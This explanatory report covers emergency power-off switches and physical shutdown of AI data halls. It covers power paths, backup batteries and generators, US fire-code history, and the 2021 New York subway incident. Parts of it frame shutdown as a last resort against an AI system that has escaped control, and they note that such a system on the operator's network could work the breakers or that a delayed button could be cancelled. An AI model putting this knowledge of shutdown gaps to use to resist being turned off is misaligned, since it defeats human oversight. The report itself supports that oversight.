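# Emergency Power-Off and Physical Shutdown of AI Data Halls

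## How electricity reaches an AI chip and where it can be cut

A data hall is a room in a data centre that holds racks of computing equipment on shared power and cooling. In an AI data hall, most of the electricity goes to accelerators, chips such as Nvidia's GPUs that train and run AI models. People can shut down the hall by using an emergency power-off (EPO) switch, opening the circuit breakers that feed the racks, or disconnecting the grid supply. An EPO is a manual control that disconnects a unit, a zone or a whole room of computer equipment at once. It comes from fire codes that long predate modern AI.

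The newer reason to cut the power is loss of control, when human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous AI system. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a policy briefing from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, sorts the ways of stopping an AI system by level, from software and networks down to physical infrastructure. The action at each level can be narrow or broad. A network operator can block one address or disconnect many, and a data centre can disconnect one chip or the whole site. Blocking addresses or restricting access may be enough to stop a malicious customer of a commercial model. An AI agent that has escaped its contained environment without its deployer's knowledge may require several broader measures together, which would disrupt everyone else more. Cutting power to a hall stops every job in the room, whoever it belongs to,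 so it makes sense mainly as a last resort, after software, account and network measures have failed.

Cutting the power differs from an orderly shutdown, in which software stops the running jobs, saves their state and then turns the machines off. After an orderly shutdown, the racks still have electricity, and an administrator can usually restart the machines over the network. Cutting the power stops the machines without warning, and they lose whatever they held only in memory. Its advantage is that it doesn't depend on the software, which operators may not trust.

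### From the substation to the rack

Electricity arrives at a large data centre from the utility's transmission lines at more than 100 kilovolts (kV). NERC's *Data Center Load Modeling Technical Reference* (2026), a draft from the body that sets reliability standards for the North American grid, describes the usual path from there. A main transformer lowers the voltage to between 13.8 and 34.5 kV, and smaller transformers on the site lower it again to about 400 to 480 volts, which most of the building's equipment uses.

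The first device that can stop the flow is a circuit breaker at the substation, a switch that opens automatically on a fault and that people can also open by hand or by a signal. Opening the breakers on the incoming lines cuts grid power to the entire site. Some grid companies require the ability to do this remotely. *Best Practices for Large Load Interconnections* (Zahedi, Zamani and Anilkumar, 2026) compares the rules of seven US utilities and grid operators. ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, requires remotely operable devices at each connection point that can interrupt a fault current and isolate the customer. The Californian utility PG&E requires a visible load-interrupting device at the connection point.

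The utility may own everything down to the main transformer, with the customer's property starting on the transformer's medium-voltage side, or the customer may have its own substation. Who owns the substation can matter a good deal in an emergency. During a 2021 fire at a data centre in Strasbourg, the local utility ruled out working on the secondary substation that fed the burning building because it belonged to the customer, according to *Rapport d’enquête sur l’incendie au sein du centre de stockage de données* (2022) by BEA-RI, the French bureau that investigates industrial accidents.

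Inside the site, medium-voltage switchgear (breakers in cabinets) splits the supply into feeders. *Scalable Reference Electrical Architectures for Modern Data Centers* (Challa, Zhou and Jhala, 2026), from Argonne National Laboratory, sets out a simplified layout for grid planning. In this layout, each feeder serves a block with 2.5 megawatts (MW) of computing. Each block has its own transformer, standby generator, transfer switch and low-voltage switchboard, plus four battery-backed supply modules and twelve distribution cabinets. Six blocks make a hall, so a site with 100 MW of computing needs 40 blocks in seven halls.

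On that pattern, a full hall has six feeders, six generators, 24 battery-backed modules and 72 distribution cabinets. Opening one feeder breaker cuts grid power to a sixth of the room. The data centre's owner normally controls these breakers, either by hand or remotely through supervisory software, which is quicker than sending someone round the building. But if the emergency involves an intruder or an AI system on the operator's network, that intruder or system may be able to operate the breakers too, which is an argument for switches that a person can work by hand.

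The battery-backed modules are uninterruptible power supplies (UPS), which use batteries and converters to carry the load from the moment the grid fails until generators take over. In the common double-conversion type, a rectifier converts alternating current to direct current and an inverter converts it back, with the battery connected between them. NERC also describes a static switch that bypasses the converters and transfers the load straight to utility or generator power if the UPS fails, and a manual bypass for technicians. Turning off a UPS at its inverter may therefore only reroute the current through a bypass. A breaker meant to cut power to the load at this stage has to sit downstream of both the inverter and the bypasses.

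Current flows from the UPS to power distribution units (PDUs), the cabinets that split a hall's supply into circuits for racks. A PDU often has its own breakers and EPO button. The button typically works through shunt trips, which are coils that open breakers when they receive a remote signal. The installer chooses which breakers to wire to each button, so one button may cut power to the racks fed by one PDU and another to the whole room.

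Many halls carry current from the PDUs along a busway, an enclosed overhead conductor from which racks draw power through plug-in boxes with breakers. *Toward Next-Generation AI Data Centers* (2026) describes this arrangement as conventional, with the path ending in a direct-current bus inside the rack, at 48 volts for example. The breaker in the plug-in box ordinarily controls the smallest load that a person can disconnect by hand, though that load is large by the standards of older computer rooms. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) gives about 140 kilowatts for a rack and 1,360 for a row at the company's Fairwater data centre near Atlanta. Beyond the rack's bus, where switching is electronic, further converters lower the voltage to the level processors use, which *EasyRider* (2026), a paper on power swings during AI training, gives as 0.8 to 1.2 volts.

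Two design choices can keep equipment running after someone cuts power at the rack. Some equipment is dual-corded, with supplies from two independent paths, and keeps running if only one is cut. Many of the largest operators also put the UPS in the racks instead of a central room, using a design from the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares hardware designs. Opening a busway breaker then starts the rack's own battery. According to NERC, planned direct-current systems for racks approaching 1 MW will also replace the central UPS, first with batteries in a power cabinet beside the racks and later with site-level batteries.

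Liquid-cooled racks depend on a coolant distribution unit (CDU), which pumps liquid through the racks and transfers their heat to the building's cooling system through a heat exchanger. Most data centres power computing and cooling through separate distribution systems, according to NERC. Cutting power to the racks can therefore leave pumps and chillers running. Critical cooling equipment has backup power, but some other cooling equipment may run from the grid alone, so chips can keep running with less cooling after the grid supply is cut, but not for long.

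Ownership divides again inside the building. In some leased data centres the landlord owns everything down to the UPS and the tenant owns the racks. In others the tenant owns the UPS too, or each side owns some. The landlord looks after the site but does not know what the tenant's machines are computing, so the company that controls the breaker may not know what opening it would stop, and the company that does know may be elsewhere. Fairwater Atlanta has this kind of split ownership. The developer QTS built it with Microsoft as the tenant, and Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* (2026) lists Microsoft as the owner of the chips and names OpenAI as a likely user.

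### Three sources, and when a hall is off

Data centres can draw power from the grid, batteries and diesel generators. The grid is the main supply. When it fails, batteries take over at once but last only minutes, which gives the generators time to start. The generators can then run for as long as they have fuel. Automatic controls switch between these sources in the same way whether a storm has cut the grid supply or an official has ordered the substation breaker opened.

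The typical times in NERC's draft show how little a hall feels of the change.

| Step | Typical time |
|---|---|
| UPS leaves its high-efficiency mode when the grid voltage goes out of range | under 2 milliseconds |
| Static transfer switch moves a load between two live sources | under 4 milliseconds |
| Computer equipment tolerates a loss of input voltage | 20 milliseconds |
| Automatic transfer switch moves the load to the generator | 10 to 30 cycles (about 0.2 to 0.5 seconds on a 60 Hz grid) |
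| Generator starts | more than 5 seconds |
| UPS battery carries the full load | several minutes |

When the grid voltage collapses, the UPS switches to battery well within the 20 milliseconds that the computers are built to tolerate, so they keep running. If the outage persists, the generator starts, the automatic transfer switch connects it, and the load moves over gradually to avoid straining the engine. The same switch automatically transfers the load back when the grid returns. Keeping the hall without power requires ensuring that nobody recloses the upstream breaker.

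How long the batteries last is partly the designer's choice. Active Power's *15 Seconds versus 15 Minutes* (2023) puts current practice at 15 minutes or more and calls that outdated, though the company has an interest in shorter times because it sells flywheels, which store far less energy. *Right-Sizing UPS Runtime for the Modern Data Center*, a newsletter paper by jasonagee, accepts five minutes, but only where the designer has documented how quickly the generators can take over and the site has at least one spare generator. The batteries also have to last long enough to save data and shut down the computing in an emergency, and that margin lets a system keep running while someone is trying to stop it. If grid power is cut and the generators are blocked, a hall might still compute for five to fifteen minutes at full load, and for longer if it used less power.

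On 22 July 2026, after a transmission line fault, numerous data centres in Northern Virginia switched to backup power and the grid lost roughly 3,000 MW of demand, according to Texas RE's *Large Load Risk*. For a grid operator, such a transfer is equivalent to shedding load, and NERC's *Risk Mitigation for Emerging Large Loads* (2026) treats it that way in its advice on emergency disconnection. But the computers keep running on backup power, so equipment that lets a utility disconnect a data centre during a power shortage may be of little use for stopping an AI system running inside it.

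BEA-RI reached the same conclusion when considering fire safety. Its investigators wrote that a data centre can supply its own power, and that making one electrically safe for firefighters means stopping the main supply, disabling the generators and discharging the batteries. A hall is therefore off, or de-energised, only when the grid feed is disconnected, the generators are prevented from starting, and the batteries are isolated or empty.

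An EPO can stop the racks much sooner by opening breakers downstream of all three sources at once. If the racks have no batteries of their own, the computers should shut off within a fraction of a second. The equipment upstream stays live, so anyone who recloses the breakers can restore power to the hall.

Not every AI site has all three sources. Some data centres for AI training have no backup for a large part of their load, because a training run can survive an interruption that a bank's payment system could not. For Fairwater Atlanta, which has 636 MW of computing according to Epoch AI, Microsoft chose a site with highly reliable grid power and did without on-site generation, UPS systems and dual-corded distribution for the GPUs. Cutting the grid feed there should stop the GPUs almost at once. Microsoft's description covers only the GPUs, however, so storage and network equipment may still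 have backup. The company has also worked on using on-site energy storage to smooth the swings in demand from large jobs, and a complete cut would have to isolate any such storage too.

A data centre can also connect directly to a power station, on the station's side of its link to the grid. If the station has two generating units, one can supply the data centre when the other fails. The data centre may therefore keep running after the utility opens its own breaker between the station and the grid. The three-part test still applies, but the "generators" are now a power station, and stopping them requires the station's owner and staff rather than the data centre's.

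Five questions therefore apply to any power cut, whether it was an accident, a response to fire or only a plan on paper. The first is how long the power took to go off, or would take. The second is what stayed live, including batteries, backup circuits and cooling. The third is whether the cut damaged the chips or stored data, or the electrical plant when the supply returned. The fourth is who else lost service, since a hall often serves many customers. The fifth is who was entitled to order the cut and whether that person could reach the switch.

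## The 1959 Pentagon fire and the rules that put emergency switches in computer rooms

On 2 July 1959, fire broke out in an Air Force statistical agency's computer room in the basement of the Pentagon. The room had no sprinklers, and its stacks of magnetic tape kept reigniting after firefighters put them out. According to Arlington Fire Journal's *Pentagon Fire* (2005), the first alarm came at 10:45 a.m., but nobody called the county fire department until 11:16. About 300 firefighters eventually responded. Their breathing apparatus lasted thirty minutes, and they needed ten to reach the fire and another ten to get out. They could put the fire out only after breaking through the concourse with jackhammers. More than 30 firefighters went to hospital. Newspapers reported no deaths, though in 2015 a reader wrote to the journal that his grandfather had helped people out of the building, gone home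 and died there of smoke inhalation.

Estimates of the loss differ by a factor of four. *U.S. Defence Secrets Lost in Big Fire* (Papers Past), a news agency report printed two days after the fire, gives $30 million and a burned area of 20,000 square feet. The NFPA gives more than $7 million and 4,000 square feet, and the Arlington Fire Journal prints the same figures. *History of the EPO (Emergency Power Off)* (Donelan, 2007) quotes an article that puts the property damage at $6.9 million and counts three IBM mainframes among the losses. The lower figures are probably more accurate, since the $30 million estimate was circulating while salvage crews were still clearing smoking debris. None of these estimates seems to include the value of the lost data. One officer said at least 7,000 tapes were gone and would take five to ten years to replace, if they could be replaced at all. Nobody knew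 the cause at the time, though some suspected defective wiring.

The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) is a private body that writes model safety codes, which become law where a state or city adopts them. It first published NFPA 75, the US fire standard for computer rooms, in 1962, according to *NFPA 75-2024* (2024), an analysis by the product-testing company UL Solutions. Richard Schlosser, an engineer who spent a week in a library tracing the emergency switch through old codes, connects the standard to the fire. In TechTarget's *Data center EPO vulnerability fixed in 2011 National Electrical Code* (2010), he says that Congress asked NFPA for rules after the fire, and that the new rules included a kill switch. The article cites no document for the request from Congress, but the dates fit, and the article that Donelan quotes gives much the same sequence of events.

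### Protecting the machines or the firefighters

People in the industry disagree about why the rules called for a switch. The reason affects who can decide to go without one, because an owner may choose to risk its own machines but can't accept a risk on a fire crew's behalf.

Donelan, who has designed data centres, holds that the switch came from an IBM recommendation to NFPA and was meant to protect property. He gives more detail in a later post, *Never push the Big Red Button (New York City subway failure)* (Donelan, 2021), which he wrote after someone pressed an emergency switch by mistake at the subway's control centre. In the 1950s, he writes, IBM published construction specifications for the rooms that housed its mainframes, and everyone else copied them. A mainframe could cost more than the building around it, so insurers wanted to limit fire damage to it. If his dates are right,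 the idea of the switch may be older than the Pentagon fire, and the fire prompted NFPA to adopt it.

The other account comes from *EPO or No*, an article in Consulting-Specifying Engineer, a trade magazine for building engineers. It gives the switch's main purpose as protecting fire crews from injury and electrocution. In an ordinary building, a firefighter can trip the main breaker. In a data centre, that may only start the generators or shift the load to batteries. A fire crew has no time to study the wiring diagrams, so it needs one control that cuts all power to the room's electrical system.

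Each account has some evidence behind it. NFPA 75's purpose clause, as UL Solutions summarises it, covers protecting computer equipment and equipment areas from fire, smoke, corrosion, heat and water, and doesn't mention people. That favours the property account, although the clause describes the whole standard, not just the switch. Reports of the 1959 fire also favour it, because they describe smoke, heat, distance and a late alarm but mention no electric shocks or difficulty in cutting the power. However, Donelan names no IBM document, and the present rules require controls that emergency responders can reach. Fire services also regard the switch as a life-saving measure, and they resisted when data centre owners asked to remove it.

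The property account therefore better explains where the switch came from, while the firefighter account explains more of why it has lasted.

### The bargain in Article 645

The National Electrical Code (NEC), which NFPA also publishes, contains the best-known requirement for an EPO. Its first four chapters apply to electrical installations generally. Later chapters add to or relax those rules for special places such as hospitals, garages and, in Article 645, rooms for information technology equipment.

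Article 645 relaxes the wiring rules for computer rooms that have an EPO and meet its other conditions. Many computer rooms have a raised floor, and the space beneath it carries both cables and cold air. Burning cable insulation there would send smoke through the building's air system, so the ordinary rules restrict what installers may put in the space and require them to fasten cables in place. Fixed cables are inconvenient where staff often move and replace machines. A room that meets the conditions of Article 645 can have loose power and data cables under the floor, and some kinds of flexible conduit that the ordinary rules forbid there. *Emergency Power Off Systems Explained*, from EC&M, a magazine for electrical engineers and contractors, describes the EPO as the trade-off for this flexibility. The looser wiring adds some fire risk, and a quick means of cutting the power offsets it.

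The concession has narrowed. Under the 2005 code, according to Consulting-Specifying Engineer, one of its two main attractions was that data cables under the floor didn't need to be the low-smoke type made for air spaces. NFPA's second draft of the 2026 edition, dated October 2024, allows ordinary data cables under the floor only where an automatic fire suppression system protects that space.

The same draft lists six conditions for using the relaxed rules. The room must have a means of disconnection that complies with section 645.10, fire-resistant walls, floor and ceiling, and no unrelated electrical equipment. Its air conditioning must either be separate from the rest of the building's or have dampers that close off the room. A recognised body must have certified the equipment, and only the staff who run and maintain it may have access to the room. *NEC Second Draft Correlating Committee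 and Ballot to Forward FINAL Ballot Results* (Caldwell, 2025) records the March 2025 vote that sent the draft forward for publication.

A designer who wires the room under the ordinary rules needs none of these permissions, and the NEC then requires no EPO. A building official writing as jar546 explains in *Understanding the 2026 NEC Changes to Article 645* that the 2026 edition moved the six conditions from section 645.4 to 645.5 but kept this option. The official admits to having enforced 645.10 for years on projects that may not have needed it, and no designer or engineer ever pointed this out. Some halls therefore probably have an EPO only because neither the designer nor the inspector had read the article closely.

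A hall that stays outside Article 645 may still need a disconnect if the city has adopted NFPA 75 or the insurer insists on it. NFPA 75 calls for a means of disconnecting all the electronic equipment in a computer room or zone, however the installer has wired it. According to EC&M, many cities have not adopted the standard, although designers often follow it anyway. How it applies depends on a documented risk assessment, which leaves a good deal to the owner.

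### What section 645.10 requires

Where Article 645 applies, section 645.10 requires an approved way to cut power to all the electronic equipment in the room or in designated zones within it. "Approved" means acceptable to the local official who enforces the code. It also requires a similar way to cut power to any air conditioning that serves only that room or zone and to close the fire and smoke dampers, so that fans don't feed the fire or carry smoke elsewhere.

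The usual method is a remote control, most often a push-button. In the 2026 draft, this is a device and circuit that operates the disconnect through a relay or equivalent. A fault in that circuit could stop the button from working, so a hall that relies on an EPO needs to test the whole chain from button to disconnect.

Computing and cooling usually have separate disconnects, but one button may operate both (jar546, *NEC 645.10*). If the owner installs two controls, a working draft of the 2026 code requires the installer to group and mark them (NFPA, 2024). The marking matters because someone who presses only the cooling control leaves the chips producing heat in still air. Pressing only the computing control leaves the cooling running, which does the chips no harm.

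The rules date from when computer rooms were air-cooled. They mention air conditioning but not the pumps and heat exchangers of a CDU. The 2024 edition of NFPA 75 added some requirements for immersion cooling, in which the equipment sits in a tank of insulating liquid. For other separate coolant systems, its chapter on building services requires only an alarm for loss of liquid. Whether an EPO also stops the coolant pumps therefore depends on how the designer wired them and what the local official approved.

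An owner may divide the room into zones, each with its own disconnect, but every zone must then have an approved way of confining fire and smoke. This discourages small zones, because the owner would have to put barriers or something similar between rows of racks that otherwise share one open space. Treating the whole hall as one zone is cheaper, and a single press then cuts power to all of it.

The controls must be in approved places that authorised staff and emergency responders can readily reach in a fire. The owner may add protection against accidental use, such as a cover over the button. These requirements concern only fire and don't give any official the power to order a shutdown for another reason.

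If a UPS is inside the computer room, its supply and output circuits must comply with the same section, and the disconnect must also separate the battery from its load. Otherwise, pressing the button could switch the equipment to battery power. This rule does not cover a UPS in a separate room. The disconnect must still cut the power that UPS sends to the computer room, but the UPS itself can stay charged and energized.

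The battery rule exempts sources of 750 volt-amperes or less, including those built into electronic equipment, which would cover a small backup unit for a single server. A battery able to carry a 140-kilowatt AI rack is far above the limit, which implies that the EPO has to disconnect it too. The 2024 edition of NFPA 75 deals separately with batteries built into computer equipment, but it requires only that the product's safety certification cover them and that the owner follow the manufacturer's instructions. According to UL Solutions, the standard explains that these batteries soften sudden power cuts and give a server time to shut down in an orderly way, which is what the person pressing the button in an emergency wants to prevent.

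NFPA (2026), a collection of proposals for the next edition of NFPA 75, reprints the current chapter on these matters. Its section on disconnection closely follows 645.10 and leaves gaps that matter to anyone hoping to use an EPO against an AI system. It sets no deadline for cutting the power, doesn't require anyone to stop the generators or open the grid connection, and has no safeguard against someone closing the breakers again. These gaps make sense in a fire code, because a crew at the scene controls who enters the room.

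The 2013 edition of NFPA 75, which EC&M quotes, also requires the power to all electronic equipment to disconnect automatically when a gas fire-suppression system floods the room. The owner can avoid this by showing through the risk assessment that the equipment needs continuous power. EC&M gives hospitals and emergency services as examples, because losing their computers could endanger more people than the fire would.

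### The 2011 exception

Data centre operators disliked the EPO because a large red button beside the exit could stop an entire business, and people pressed it by accident or as sabotage. On Easter Sunday 2003, the EPO cut power to a data centre that Tom Roberts managed for Trinity Information Services, a healthcare company, as clinical systems were starting to go live. The local fire authority then let Roberts bypass the switch. In 2008 the EPO cut the power again, because the building plans did not show a loop in the wiring that went around the bypass.

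Roberts sat on the board of AFCOM, an association of data centre managers. From 2007, AFCOM and the Uptime Institute, which advises on data centre reliability, campaigned to change the code. Some very large companies had already tried to pressure NFPA and failed. The new group looked for allies among fire officials instead, and Schlosser's research into the history of the switch was part of that effort. Schlosser told TechTarget that firefighters found it hard to give up a switch at the door and saw the change as "a big step backwards" for safety. The campaigners proposed that an owner could either move the switch to a locked room that firefighters could enter, much like an elevator closet, or keep a trained supervisor on duty around the clock to meet the crew and shut the hall down.

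The proposal cleared its last opportunity for objections in June 2010, and both ideas found their way into the 2011 code. Owners no longer had to put an EPO at each principal exit and could agree a location with the local official. Owners of what the code calls a "critical operations data system" could do without remote controls altogether if they met five conditions:

- an approved procedure for cutting power and stopping air movement in the room or zone
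- qualified staff continuously available to advise emergency responders and show them how to disconnect the power
- a smoke detection system
- a suitable, approved fire suppression system
- cables under any raised floor that meet specified standards

A facility that uses the exception can omit the button but must still have some means of cutting the power. A critical operations data system is defined as one that must run continuously for public safety, emergency management, national security or business continuity. Almost any commercial data centre could claim business continuity, and a company that sells access to AI models would have little trouble making the case. EC&M also describes the definition as open to broad interpretation, but a claim still needs the local official's acceptance.

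NFPA 75 now has its own alternative to remote controls, with nearly the same five conditions, but it doesn't require an owner to show that the system is critical. Both codes also exempt integrated electrical systems, a category meant for places such as nuclear power stations and paper mills, where a sudden loss of power would be dangerous and staff must shut equipment down in a set order.

A hall without an emergency power-off button takes longer to shut down, and the shutdown depends more on which staff are present. In Argonne National Laboratory's layout for a 15 MW hall, staff would have to open breakers on the output side of 24 battery-backed modules, or at 72 distribution cabinets, unless they could do it remotely and still trusted the operator's network. The five conditions for omitting the button set no time limit for the shutdown procedure. They require staff who can advise firefighters,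 which is a different job from disconnecting a hall quickly while its owner disputes the decision.

### How many AI halls have an EPO

Nobody seems to have published a count of how many large AI sites have an EPO that covers a whole hall. The nearest thing to evidence is Donelan's 2021 statement that several technology companies around the world had copied data centre designs of his that have no EPO. He doesn't name the companies, and he has an interest in his designs' success. His main point, that a data centre can comply with the code without an EPO, is still sound, and the official who posts as jar546 reads the code the same way.

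Owners of new AI halls have good reasons to leave out the switch. Permission to run loose power cables under the floor was a large part of what they got in return for installing it, and many new halls have less use for those cables because they feed their racks from an overhead busway. A false alarm is also more disruptive when it stops a training run across thousands of chips. An AI hall therefore may not have a red button by the door. The electrical drawings and the local official's approval would show whether a particular site has one.

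In January 2026, Lee Kaiser of ORR Protection Systems, a fire protection company, proposed that NFPA 75 should apply to every computer room with more than 1,000 square feet of space, more than 500 kilowatts of computing, or any single rack of 30 kilowatts or more. This would cover any hall full of AI racks. In a related proposal, Kaiser valued the equipment in an AI data centre at more than $8 million per rack, so the old argument for protecting expensive machines is as strong as it was in the mainframe era.

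Other proposals deal with the disconnects and their controls. Charles Macaulay of Microsoft suggested extending the battery rule to a UPS in a separate room and reserving a place in the standard for rack-mounted batteries. The revised rule would require the disconnect to separate the UPS from its load, whereas the present text refers to the battery. Joshua Griffith of the US Army Corps of Engineers proposed a cybersecurity chapter that would keep the networks for electrical and cooling controls apart from customers' systems, making it harder for an AI system running on the racks to reach the breakers. By contrast, AIM-SAFENET proposed that the standard mention its own product, which uses AI to predict faults and can cut the power by itself.

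Rules also vary outside the United States. Donelan writes that other countries' electrical codes have equivalents of Article 645 that likewise allow flexible wiring in exchange for an emergency switch, but he gives no examples. French rules had not led to a general cut-off at the Strasbourg data centre that burned in 2021.

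## The emergency switch pressed by mistake at New York's subway control centre in 2021

On the evening of 29 August 2021, someone pressed an EPO button at the control centre of the New York subway. Some of the centre's equipment lost power for 84 minutes, and the outage disrupted about half the subway. The equipment ran from a power distribution unit (PDU) with an EPO button, as equipment does in many AI data halls. Few accidental presses have a published timeline, but this one does because the state hired two engineering firms, WSP and HDR, to investigate.

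### From the button to the open breaker

The EPO button is part of a low-power control circuit, separate from the one that feeds the racks. Pressing it operates a relay, a small electrically driven switch, which signals the shunt trip in each breaker the installer has connected. The shunt trip releases a latch, and a spring forces the breaker's contacts apart.

The breaker opens in less than a tenth of a second. Schneider Electric's *What is the response time of the shunt trip and shunt close* gives 40 to 60 milliseconds for the Masterpact NW, a large breaker. Eaton (2006) gives 35 milliseconds for its Magnum breakers, and NOARK gives 10 to 60 milliseconds for smaller ones. A relay usually adds a few hundredths of a second at most, so the breakers should be open about a tenth of a second after the press. The computers stop almost immediately after that.

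A shunt trip needs electricity to work, so a broken wire or a lost supply in the control circuit disables the button. An undervoltage release instead opens the breaker when its control voltage disappears, so a broken wire cuts power to the racks. It suits an owner who worries more about a failed shutdown than a false one. Elliott Electric lists a version with an optional delay of 100 to 1,000 milliseconds, which stops the breaker from tripping at every brief voltage dip and would add at most a second to a deliberate shutdown.

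A button on one PDU normally opens only that cabinet's breakers, while a button for the whole room has to signal every PDU, or every UPS upstream of them. Where several UPSs must switch off together, Schneider Electric advises using only a remote signal wired through all of them, not the button on the front of a unit.

UPS models in the same product range can also respond differently to an EPO signal. According to the manufacturer APC, the signal trips a battery breaker and the breaker on the mains feed in the smaller Symmetra PX models. On the 100-kilowatt model it trips only the battery breakers, and the owner needs an optional shunt trip upstream to cut the incoming power. The smaller models don't record the EPO in their event log, which would make it harder to work out what had happened.

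After an EPO, someone normally has to restore the power by hand, because power that came back by itself could electrocute someone or restart a fire. A tripped breaker stays open until a person or a closing signal resets it. Schneider Electric's *What is EPO in Smart-UPS SRT?* describes a UPS that shuts off without switching to battery and needs a manual restart. In the computer science department's server room at the University of California, San Diego, staff need a key to reset the EPO and must first confirm that the danger has passed, according to the university's *Emergency Power Off*.

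Fermilab's *Controls Power Outage Response* (2025) covers the computers that control the laboratory's particle accelerators. To reset the EPO, staff consult the controls experts, check that the UPS is working, press a reset button on the wall and then reset two breakers in the pump room. The EPO also operates automatically when the UPS battery runs out, so the computers stay off after the grid returns until someone resets it. In data centres, automatic switches usually reconnect the load.

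A Masterpact NW breaker takes only 70 to 80 milliseconds to close after it receives the signal. Restoring power takes longer because staff must first find out which breakers have opened and why, and decide whether it is safe to close them.

### The evening of 29 August

At 20:25 the voltage from the utility, Con Edison, dipped for a few milliseconds. Several pieces of mechanical equipment at the subway's Rail Control Center stopped, and staff worked to restart them. At 21:06 someone pressed the EPO button on one of the building's PDUs, cutting power to everything connected to it. Staff reset its breakers at 22:30. By 23:15 all systems were back to normal, according to the HDR timeline in Mass Transit's *MTA's Aug. 29 power outage attributed to human error*.

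The power was off for 84 minutes, and the systems needed another 45 minutes to recover. Bloomberg (2021) reported that train service was disrupted for five hours in all. The Associated Press reported that passengers on two of the stuck trains walked out onto the tracks instead of waiting for rescuers, and emergency crews then had to search the tunnels before service could resume.

The loss of a single PDU affected about 80 trains, though counts differ slightly. The Associated Press reports more than 80. Norwood News' *MTA Shares Preliminary Findings of Recent Subway Power Outage Investigation* reports 83 and two organised evacuations. Newsday reports 80, about half of those running at the time, and more than 600 stranded riders.

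The first official explanation was wrong. The morning after the outage, Governor Kathy Hochul blamed an unprecedented surge as the centre returned from backup to normal power, according to a transcript in *Governor Hochul Directs Review of System Breakdown*, published by the MTA, which runs the subway. The engineers found that an interruption of a few milliseconds could not by itself explain the failure.

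Accounts of the backup supply also conflict. Newsday reported that a backup system had failed to activate after the dip, while Janno Lieber, the MTA's acting head, said in CBS News' *Officials* that the batteries had worked. Lieber's version fits the timeline better, because the equipment on that PDU kept power through the dip and lost it only 41 minutes later.

### How certain the investigators were

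WSP found that the "most likely cause" of the shutdown was someone pressing the button by hand, according to findings that Donelan posted to a mailing list for network engineers. WSP relied on the electrical equipment's logs and the manufacturer's assessment, which are fairly strong evidence.

The evidence that it was an accident is weaker. The reports called an accident a "strong possibility" because the plastic guard over the button was missing, as it still was when WSP investigated. The published accounts don't identify the person who pressed the button or include their explanation. A missing guard makes an accident easier, but it doesn't rule out someone pressing the button deliberately, perhaps in the belief that it would help restart the failed equipment. Lieber said only that a button appeared to have been pushed by accident.

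Both firms were more definite about the slow recovery. WSP wrote that maintenance staff took unacceptably long to restore the critical equipment. HDR blamed how the centre organised its maintenance and the lack of a proper system for monitoring power distribution. Bloomberg reported that staff also had no clear guidelines for restoring power. WSP advised setting up the electrical equipment's communications to stay active so that staff could see its condition.

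The firms also recommended installing a modern building management system, reorganising maintenance, and adding equipment to give the building's electrical loads an alternative supply where feasible. The MTA agreed to install more cable connections to provide this alternative supply. With a second supply, pressing the switch on one PDU by mistake would do much less harm, but pressing it deliberately would also be less effective.

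Monitoring helps staff find out which breakers have opened after an accidental shutdown, and helps whoever ordered a deliberate shutdown confirm that all of them have opened.

### Other accidents, and how common they are

Many mistaken presses happen because the button is beside the exit. IEEE's *Identifying and Eliminating Single Points of failure* (2017), a talk on preventing outages, warns that people sometimes mistake the EPO for the button that opens the door. TechTarget's *What is an emergency power off (EPO) button?* describes accidental presses as historically a major cause of data centre outages, usually because of this confusion, but gives no figures. Older installations remain despite the 2011 change to the US code.

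Trained staff can also press an EPO button by accident. Matthew Huff, an engineer who replied to Donelan's post about the subway, recalled a primary school's visit to an insurance company's data centre about 25 years earlier. An operator stood between the children and the mainframe to protect it, leaned back, and hit its EPO button.

*Blackout and Weather-Driven EDS Incidents Underscore the Need for Stronger Operational Discipline* (2025), an alert from the US offshore safety regulator BSEE, describes a similar mistake in another industry. The crew of a drillship operated the wrong emergency control cabinet, which contributed to a blackout. The ship, which uses its engines to hold position over a well, then had to disconnect from the well in an emergency, and the incident caused pollution.

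Nobody seems to publish a count of accidental EPO presses. The closest figures come from an Uptime Institute survey of more than 450 data centre operators in February and March 2026 (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, *Annual outage analysis 2026*, 2026). Of 220 respondents, 92% considered human error at least a minor contributor to their significant outages over the past three years. Of 199 respondents asked how people had contributed, 59% chose staff failing to follow procedures and 36% chose incorrect procedures.

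These figures cover every kind of mistake, including software changes and poor installation, so accidental presses probably account for only a small part of the total. The figures are also the respondents' own judgements, and the analysts warn that answers may vary with a person's job. The survey is more useful as evidence about recovery, because the New York centre's missing guidelines and weak organisation are common failures.

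In a separate survey from 2025, the share of serious outages that operators blamed on fire suppression systems rose by six percentage points, but only 96 operators answered the question, so the rise amounts to about six outages. Donnellan and colleagues suggest that accidental activation may partly explain it. Accidental activation matters for EPOs because a suppression system can also cut the power when it goes off.

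### Safeguards and what they cost

A cover is the simplest protection, and lifting it takes perhaps a second. Pressing the switch then requires two separate movements, which someone leaning on a wall is unlikely to make. The data centre standard TIA-942 calls for a cover and a warning label wherever the local authority requires an EPO, according to EPI, a training company. Some countries don't allow a cover, and their rules take precedence over the standard.

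Buying the wrong cover can make matters worse. Tony Finch, in *Famous operational issues* (2021), a thread on the same engineers' mailing list, explains that one kind prevents accidental presses, while the other locks the button down after a press so that nobody can release it until everything is safe. Finch's colleagues ordered a cover after a series of accidents and discovered that it was the second kind only after it was in place. The second kind is useful for a deliberate shutdown because it makes the press harder to undo.

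Holding the EPO signal on gives some protection against people closing the breakers again. However, Elliott Electric warns that if the installer has left out an auxiliary contact, a breaker reclosed while its shunt trip is still receiving the signal may take one or two seconds to trip again. In that time, power can flow back into a damaged circuit, though a rack of computers would not have time to restart.

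Signs add no delay and directly address the confusion over the door release. An alarm that sounds when someone lifts the cover, which TechTarget recommends, adds no delay either and gives the person a chance to stop. In a reply to Donelan's post, another engineer expected pressing the switch to set off a loud alarm and flashing beacons. These would come too late to prevent the outage, but staff would know its cause at once and might avoid most of a delay like the hour New York lost.

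A longer delay gives people time to cancel a mistaken press. For example, an owner could make the button start a countdown of ten or thirty seconds, with an alarm and a cancel switch. That wait could be fatal if an electrical fault had started a fire or someone was receiving a shock. It would also let anyone who disagreed with stopping an AI system cancel the shutdown. The fraction-of-a-second delay available on an undervoltage release avoids both problems, but it only filters out electrical disturbances and is too short for a person to react.

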